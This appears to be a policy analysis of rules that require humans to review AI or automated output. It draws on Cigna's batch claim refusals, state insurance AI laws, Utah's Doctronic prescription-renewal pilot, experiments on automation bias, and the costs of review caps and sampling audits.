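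Those studies examine the effects of private equity ownership, not the rules that restrict it. They also cover hospitals and nursing homes, whereas SB 351 governs medical and dental practices. A review of 55 studies, also cited in the brief, found mixed effects on quality, with more evidence of harm than of improvement.

No study appears to link either doctrine to the quality of professional review. Comparing California with Florida would reveal little because the states differ in many other ways. A better study would measure visit lengths and missed diagnoses before and after Oregon's 2029 deadline at practices that already have management companies, and compare the changes with those at similar practices in a state that kept its old rules.

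Critics say states seldom enforce the corporate-practice doctrine. Oregon legislative staff cited "A Doctrine in Name Only", a 2023 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and California described its Carbon Health settlement as the first of its kind after nearly a century of prohibition. Critics also say the rules protect incumbents. The Eugene case gives them some support because the group that sued was trying to keep its own contract, though its complaint could still be valid.

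Weak enforcement makes it harder to argue that ownership rules block investment. The American Medical Association cites a count of 484 private equity investments in physician practices in 2021, up from 75 in 2012, although most states already had some form of the corporate-practice doctrine. Lawyers disagree about whether the new rules will change this. In *California’s SB 351 Becomes Law* (2025), the law firm Weintraub predicted "business as usual" because it thought the law only restated existing limits. Watkins, Saran and Franco (2026) wrote in *California Attorney General Files Amicus Brief Scrutinizing Continuity Agreements* that the attorney general was seeking a stricter reading of the doctrine. If the appeals court agrees with him, investors will have less security for the money they put into a practice.

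Hannon (2026) argues in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger* that doctors who can't get outside capital will join large hospital systems. This is a serious objection to relying on ownership rules to safeguard review. A doctor who leaves an investor-backed practice for a hospital may still have a manager who sets her schedule, and the new Oregon and California laws would do little to stop that manager from shortening her visits.

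## Laws that require a human to review AI output

Ownership rules protect the judgement of doctors who treat patients, but they do little about the doctors whom health insurers employ to decide which claims to pay. The federal kickback ban doesn't cover those doctors' refusals either. Since 2024, at least 12 states have passed laws on this kind of claim review, many of them after reports that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, were signing refusals that software had prepared.

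### Cigna's 1.2-second refusals

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable conditions for each test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to refuse. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

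Internal records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Working 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. One colleague refused more than 80,000 claims in two months and another refused more than 63,000, so the three seem to account for most of the total.

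PXDX made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse claims it had previously paid. A refusal normally went through a nurse and a medical director, which could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. With PXDX, a refusal cost almost nothing. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal, so patients would challenge few of its mistakes.

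Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently looked at the records, so a rule requiring only that someone open the file would not have helped van Terheyden.

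Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine services. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it refuses a claim. It also said PXDX is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The point about care is fair, but van Terheyden still received a bill.

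Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PXDX. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. He found that three plaintiffs lacked standing because Cigna's unrebutted evidence showed that their claims never went through PXDX. He also found that none of the six plaintiffs had properly stated a claim for denied benefits, but he let them try again (Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025)).

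But Drozd let the plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to the people it insured. Their plans said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide, in the judge's words, "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

Nobody has yet proved the allegations in court. In August 2026, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna asked for a short extension, to 29 October, of the deadline for the plaintiffs to seek permission to represent a wider class. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) lists a trial date of November 2027 and mentions a parallel case in Connecticut. By the time of the request, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

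Drozd's ruling depends on what the plans promised. An insurer can rewrite its plans, but not a state law that requires a doctor to decide.

### What the state laws require

California acted first, with Senate Bill 1120 of 2024. The table compares it with four laws from 2025 and seven from 2026. The summaries of the 2025 laws come from the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), and those of the 2026 laws come mostly from Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). A dash means that the summary mentions no such provision.

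| Law | Who must review or decide, and by what standard | Records, disclosure and audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed doctor or other competent licensed professional decides medical necessity; the software may not refuse, delay or change care on that ground | State may inspect the software |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director reviews each refusal individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on any other source | – |
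| Maryland HB 820 | AI may not replace a health care provider's judgement | Quarterly reports on whether AI was used in refusals; regular accuracy reviews |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or changing care | Insurer discloses AI use |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | State may audit and inspect the tools |
| Alabama SB 63 | AI may not be the sole decision-maker; decisions reflect the patient's own circumstances | Insurer discloses AI use |
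| Colorado HB 26-1139 | A competent licensed or regulated professional reviews and approves each refusal; AI output alone is not enough | AI system keeps audit logs; periodic performance reviews; disclosures to the state |
| Georgia SB 444 | Decisions may not rest solely on AI or other software | – |
| Illinois SB 3114 | A person makes or reviews each decision to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed | – |
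| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request | – |
| Utah SB 319 | The reviewer of a refusal uses independent medical judgement and doesn't rely solely on any other source | Insurer publishes approval and refusal figures and discloses AI use |
| Washington SB 5395 | Only a licensed doctor or health professional may refuse on grounds of medical necessity; AI may not be the sole means | AI transparency rules |

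None of these entries includes a volume cap, a minimum review time or a limit on payment per signature, though a short summary could omit such a rule. The full text of Colorado's law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), contains none of the three, so a Colorado doctor could sign hundreds of refusals a day without breaking any numerical limit.

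Colorado's law describes its audit logs as records of the AI system, which limits their use as a check on human reviewers. The logs must show compliance with the whole section, including the requirement for human approval, so the state could argue that they must record who approved each refusal and when. An investigator could then work out how many refusals a doctor signed per hour. But the law doesn't explicitly require the logs to include the reviewer's time. Insurers must also tell the state their reviewers' qualifications and whether a human must approve refusals, but not how many cases each reviewer handles.

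Bills that would limit or publish the number of reviews per doctor seem to be rare, and none appears to have become law. Pennsylvania's House Bill 1663, proposed in 2023, would instead have required reviewers to open the patient's records and document their review before refusing a claim that an algorithm had flagged. It did not pass before the legislative session ended.

A disclosure rule would add little work for an insurer like Cigna, because the company already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. If a state published these counts, an insurer could lower each doctor's count by spreading the same refusals among more doctors.

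### How far the wording reaches

The "not solely" standard is the weakest. If software recommends refusing 400 claims and a doctor approves all 400 refusals in eight minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, the insurer can still say that the refusals did not rest solely on AI. Colorado's law requires "human review and approval", so a regulator could argue that the doctor approved the refusals without reviewing them. But the law doesn't define a review, and the regulator would need evidence of what the doctor did.

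The Arizona and Utah standard of independent medical judgement is harder to meet by simply clicking to approve. A doctor who adopts the software's recommendation without judging the case herself has broken the rule, even if the recommendation was right. Proving a violation is still difficult in ordinary cases. If she spends two minutes on each file and agrees with the software 98% of the time, she may be deferring to it, or the software may be good.

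Texas has the strictest wording, which bars automated systems from making a refusal even in part. Read literally, this could stop software from recommending refusals. But the law permits automated tools for administrative support and fraud detection, and an insurer might describe a program that sorts claims into "likely to refuse" and "likely to pay" as administrative support.

The laws also differ on whether they would cover PXDX. Cigna says it isn't AI, and an insurer could argue that a fixed list of tests and diagnoses isn't an "artificial intelligence system" under Colorado's law. California avoids this dispute by covering algorithms and other software tools as well as AI. Arizona's rule applies whatever the technology, because it forbids sole reliance on any other source. Washington's law may not cover PXDX, because it builds on rules for prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves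 treatment in advance, and PXDX refused payment after treatment. State insurance laws generally don't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, and Illinois expressly excludes them.

Most of the laws restrict only refusals, and Colorado explicitly allows AI to speed up approvals. This makes sense for insurance, since a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money and a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care or with a bill. It also means that if a proper review costs $200 and the test costs $150, the insurer saves money by paying the claim. Alan Muney, who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay lower-cost claims for this reason. A strictly enforced review requirement might therefore help patients mostly by making small refusals unprofitable, without making doctors any better at reviewing them.

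It is too early to know whether this will happen. Of the seven laws from 2026, those in Washington, Iowa and Alabama took effect between June and October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law a year later. California's law took effect in January 2025, but it would be hard to attribute a fall in refusals there to the law without a comparison with similar insurers in other states.

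### General definitions of human involvement

Some broader laws try to define what a human reviewer has to contribute. California's privacy regulations count a person as involved in an automated decision only if she can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business has to follow extra rules, such as notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such systems for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the extra rules.

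British law has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and people have a right to contest such a decision and obtain human intervention. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and to have the authority and competence to reject it. The regulator also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This goes further than the American insurance laws because the organisation must be able to show that its reviewers did some work.

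Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it themselves would have shown it was wrong. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

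These provisions include little about how much time reviewers should have. An employer could buy a well-designed hiring system, train staff to override it and then give each of them 500 applications a day. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to recognise a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If they do work separately, this avoids the main fault of the nurses' double-checks, which were rarely independent.

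The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Utah's plan to replace full review with samples

Utah is testing whether it can reduce human review of AI prescription renewals in stages. An AI system run by the company Doctronic asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, checks their prescription records and decides whether to renew. It can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed it and it isn't a controlled substance. State law would normally forbid this, but Utah can suspend its rules for a company during a supervised trial. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to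 intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The state and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
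| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The system must also pass complicated or worrying cases to a doctor in every phase, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

The change from phase one to phase two matters more than the sampling rate. In phase one a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal, but in phase two the patient may have been taking the medicine for days before anyone reviews the renewal. By phase three, review protects few individual patients. If 2,000 people a month renew a prescription and 1% of the renewals contain an error, a 5% sample will include, on average, one of the 20 errors. Sampling is mainly useful for showing whether the system is getting worse.

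The state has since made the first threshold stricter. Originally, Doctronic could move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the state must still approve the move, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the system makes a dangerous error in one renewal in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one in 250 cases is only 22%. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original list of medicines, doctors will review 2,250 cases before every group has moved on. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous error then rises to about 89%, assuming the doctors recognise it.

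Under the contract, every renewal goes out under a doctor's name and licence, but the state agreed not to discipline a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other health care providers. From phase two, that name can be on a renewal that no doctor has seen. The state's website says that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are untouched, which is hard to reconcile with this clause. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. The arrangement at least openly allows a doctor to be named without reviewing the renewal, and it puts more of the responsibility on the company that designed the system.

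### Doctronic's results so far

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the public launch in January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

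This means the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would side with the AI on roughly two-thirds of those, leaving about 22 that both doctors questioned. Counting only those 22 makes the system look better because only disagreements got a second opinion, and a second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted.

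Whether a company may reduce its reviews could depend on whether agreement is measured against the first doctor's opinion or the combined one. Doctronic's original contract requires it to measure agreement but sets no minimum. In newer trials that let AI start certain treatments, such as creams for mild acne, Utah requires two independent doctors to approve every prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases and no missed safety stops, and it must later sample at least 10% of cases a month. Doctronic would pass a 95% test only on the combined opinion. It would fail on either measure under Utah's second renewal trial, which requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

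Rewarding agreement is also risky, because a doctor who approves every AI recommendation without reading it produces 100% agreement and makes the system look ready for less supervision. The British regulator treats routine agreement as a possible sign that nobody is reviewing, while Utah treats it as evidence that the AI is safe. Either can be true, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Doctronic's own doctors supplied these results, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh, but they questioned 9% of renewals, which suggests that they read at least some files. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could provide stronger evidence if its doctors reach their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

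In the other 28% of cases, the AI referred the request to a doctor instead of renewing the prescription, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the system may then also refer fewer dangerous cases. The phase one figures would also come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

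About three months into the trial, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Because doctors had checked every renewal before it went out, the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of how safe the later phases would be.

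The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was in place. The board recommended suspending the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The board and the department have since set up a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

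### Garfield, an AI law firm

England has approved a similar arrangement for legal work. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software drafts reminder letters and court documents and guides clients through the small claims process.

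The SRA asked how the firm would check its work and protect clients' confidential information. Garfield's software is not allowed to propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the firm produces. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he was checking all the output himself and planned to check only samples later.

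Unlike Utah, the SRA did not announce how many cases Garfield must complete before that change, how accurate it must be or how large the sample must be. The firm doesn't seem to have published its error rate either, so there is little basis for judging whether sampling would be safe. The client's approval helps to check facts such as the amount of the debt, but the client also wants the money. The alleged debtor, who is most likely to suffer from a mistake, has no part in the review. Debtors can dispute a claim in court, but many never reply, and the court can then enter judgment against them without examining the evidence.

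## How people review AI output and what each tool would change

Agreement rates like Doctronic's can't show how carefully doctors check AI output, but experiments with planted errors can.

### How often reviewers accept planted errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but the programmers caught only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

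The seven programmers who called themselves advanced caught 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Catch rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so any single figure for how well people review AI output partly depends on which errors the researchers planted.

Doctors did no better in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who asked them to review AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged, and that 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

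A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might also have got it wrong alone, so acceptance rates alone don't show how much harm the AI did. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. A comparison group that saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The advice made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong suggestion led someone to abandon a correct estimate.

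Earlier experiments found much larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

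Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, as does a professional paid per signature. This is a good reason to discount some of the older results, but the doctors in Biro's experiment were also experts on a familiar task.

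### Whether time, delay or written reasons help

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. As with colonoscopy times, some of the difference probably arose because programmers who found the defect then had to fix it.

Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half the images. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct estimates more often, but it made their errors larger when they did, and it made them rely more on the AI. This gives some support to rules that protect review time, though the experiment tested the effect of hurrying experts, not of requiring a minimum review time.

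In the best-known study on forcing people to think, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

Later work suggests that the type of interruption matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt on people checking AI-written plans and drafts. Those who answered "what if" questions missed errors most often, and those who examined the AI's assumptions did so least often. Nobody seems to have run a recent trial of compulsory delays or written reasons with professionals, so the case for either still relies on studies like these.

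The AI's explanations are an unreliable substitute for the reviewer's own reasons. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the page listing a patient's allergies could therefore help more than a paragraph about why a prescription is safe.

Making reviewers do extra work when they disagree with an AI can do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when each correction took more effort. A form that requires written reasons only when the reviewer rejects a draft would create this problem. If a law requires reasons, it should require as much writing for approval as for rejection.

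### What happens as the AI gets more accurate

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simple model to predict how a sensible reviewer responds to a better AI. Suppose it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it, and costs someone c minutes later if she doesn't. She should keep checking until the chance that an error remains has fallen to

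q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

At that point, one more minute of checking saves only one minute of expected trouble. If the share of drafts with an error, q, is higher than q†, she reaches this point after κ × ln(q ÷ q†) minutes. The table uses Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which make q† about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
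| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach the public. This holds if the reviewer searches steadily. With other search patterns, the rate of such errors gradually changes.

Under the model, the reviewer's employer may also check too little if it bears only part of the loss from errors. If the public loses 600 minutes to an escaped error but the employer loses only 60, the employer's threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. At an error rate of 5%, it would save money by not checking at all, and the public would receive about six times as many errors as in the table.

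False confidence has a similar effect. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the actual rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

Human reviewers also tend to miss rare errors, as the experiments with baggage images and mammograms showed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells. Taking a majority vote among seven students increased the misses, because most of them tended to miss the same cells. An office that adds a second or third reviewer should therefore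 let any one of them stop a file.

Alertness can also fade quickly. In the programming experiment, participants caught half the hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers, but they suggest that an occasional obvious failure won't keep a reviewer careful for long.

### Two cases where people reviewed less

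In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to a system in which AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

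Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm (98.5% specificity). Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced reading workload by 44% (ecancer).

This is strong evidence that a second human reading isn't always necessary, but a radiologist still read every scan, so it doesn't show that the first can be dropped. The trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. These results don't show whether fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers found by screening with AI might never have caused harm.

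The second case comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Proposed code changes per developer roughly doubled. The total number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose by only half.

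| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, so the company saw no obvious collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem and choose to undo the change. They might patch the code instead, or miss a security hole for years. As He and colleagues warn, the reversal rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

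The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers still seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more files.

### Caps, review times and logs

Software that produces a file can also count it, so a volume cap on AI work would be easy to enforce. Deciding what counts as one file would be harder. At He's company, the median AI-written change altered 66 lines of code, compared with 41 for other changes. A firm under a cap could also set its software to combine several documents into one. US regulators faced a similar problem when they had to decide how much of a screener's daily limit an AI-assisted Pap slide should use.

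AI can also take up reviewers' time with unnecessary text. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes Dartmouth research on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The AI drafts were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A cap on the number of messages wouldn't prevent each one from taking longer to check.

Many workplaces already have automatic logs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to study how 75 health professionals in New York handled AI drafts, and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

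Logs are much harder to interpret than to collect. Programmers who caught a hidden defect went without typing for 62% of their time on the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye tracking was unreliable too. A log that stops counting time when the keyboard is idle would therefore leave out time that careful reviewers spend reading. Total time is also a limited measure, since reading speed barely predicted which screeners found abnormal slides in the trial of the Genius Pap test system.

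A minimum review time would also need frequent revision. In Lijo's example, the best checking time falls from 15.8 minutes to less than one minute as the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%. A ten-minute minimum would be too short at the 20% error rate and much longer than needed at 1%.

### Written reasons and pay

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of scientific papers should largely ignore the prose, because AI can now produce long, competent writing with little effort. The same argument applies to a professional's written reasons for approving a draft. AI explanations can also mislead reviewers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

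A better record would be the answer the reviewer enters before the software shows her the AI's. It would show whether she can do the work independently, and deciding first reduces over-reliance on the AI. But this takes about as long as working without AI, so an employer could require it for only one file in 20, chosen at random.

This wouldn't necessarily improve decisions. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but the doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. If this result is common, a reviewer's independent answers may be more useful for measuring the AI's accuracy than for overruling it.

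AI makes pay per signature more dangerous because software can give a reviewer far more drafts to approve. Banning such pay would remove the temptation to rush, but people also defer to AI when nothing rewards haste. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points. When participants had a stake in being right, the loss shrank by only about a third, to 11 points.

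### Audits, planted errors and AI auditors

Audits by sampling need larger samples when mistakes are rarer. In Lijo's example, an auditor would need to find 352 sound drafts in a row to be 95% confident that human checking is no longer worthwhile. If the error-rate threshold were 0.1% instead of 0.85%, the auditor would need about 3,000.

AI can do much of this checking cheaply. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports in which Gertz and colleagues had planted errors. GPT-4, now several generations old, caught 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. It cost $0.03 per report, while the fastest human reader cost $0.42.

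Suppose 2% of 10,000 signed files contain an error, and an AI auditor flags 83% of those files and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 655 files, of which about 165 contain an error. A random sample of 655 would contain about 13 files with errors. People would still need to check a few files the AI hadn't flagged.

An AI auditor may be an especially poor judge of drafts by the same model, since it could repeat the original mistake. It can also defer too much, as Lijo's reviewer did when Lijo told it to expect few errors. An auditor, human or AI, should therefore not know who wrote the draft or whether someone has already approved it. A licensing board should have a person confirm any error the auditor reports before it disciplines anyone.

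AI can also write realistic errors for planted test cases. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and practise on images with known answers. In the real work, 20% of the images showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised that share in the practice images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. Frequent planted errors might also help reviewers of AI drafts miss fewer real errors, but with some false alarms.

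### Who would hold the logs

Employers and software suppliers usually hold the records of how people review AI output. He and colleagues could study such records only because a company gave them access, and they can't share the data. A firm that approves files in seconds has little reason to give researchers the same access.

A regulator could require firms to deposit a copy of each day's log with an independent body, which would make later changes easy to detect. The accountant Benjamin Borgers had staff re-date old audit papers, which is a good reason not to let firms hold the only copy. The independent body would need only the file number, the times and the decision, not patients' or clients' details.

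The reviewer should also have a copy of the time log. If her employer gives her 30 seconds per file and later blames her for an error, the log is her best defence. The employer could also use the log to rank staff by speed, so any rule that requires one should forbid that use.

### What review costs

Suppose software produces 10,000 files a day and a reviewer costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The last column divides the cost among all 10,000 files.

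| Rule | Time per reviewed file | Reviewers | Daily cost | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every file, at most 100 per person | 4.8 minutes | 100 | $120,000 | $12.00 |
| Review every file, 1,000 per person | 29 seconds | 10 | $12,000 | $1.20 |
| Review a 5% sample, at most 100 per person | 4.8 minutes | 5 | $6,000 | $0.60 |

Reviewing a 5% sample takes one-twentieth as much time as reviewing every file under the same cap, and half as much as looking at every file for 29 seconds.

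The sample stops few errors directly. If 2% of files contain an error and a reviewer with 4.8 minutes catches three-quarters of the errors in the files she reviews, full review stops 150 of the 200 errors and the sample stops seven or eight. The hurried reviewers would match the sample by catching only 4% of all errors. Like Utah's monthly samples, the sample is mainly useful for showing when the system is getting worse.

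Both careful options cost $800 for each error caught. If the AI improves so that only 0.1% of files contain an error, that cost rises to $16,000. This may be reasonable for catching a dangerous prescription, but hardly for catching a wrong date in a routine letter.

A cap of 100 files per reviewer keeps 100 reviewers in work for every 10,000 files, however accurate the software becomes. Supporters can fairly say that the cap protects the public. It prevents firms from undercutting each other by rushing, as laboratories did when they sold Pap tests for $1, and it gives reviewers enough time to find errors.

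Critics can call the same rule a barrier that preserves paid work for licence holders. If software can produce a simple legal letter for $3 and compulsory review raises the price to $15, some people will go without. Professions usually help write their own caps, and they benefit when a cap is low.

Planting errors in the files could help settle the dispute. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors at 100 files a day but 30% at 300, the cap protects the public. If they catch 75% at both volumes, a cap of 100 mainly protects jobs. A legislature could make the cap expire unless the regulator publishes this kind of evidence every few years.

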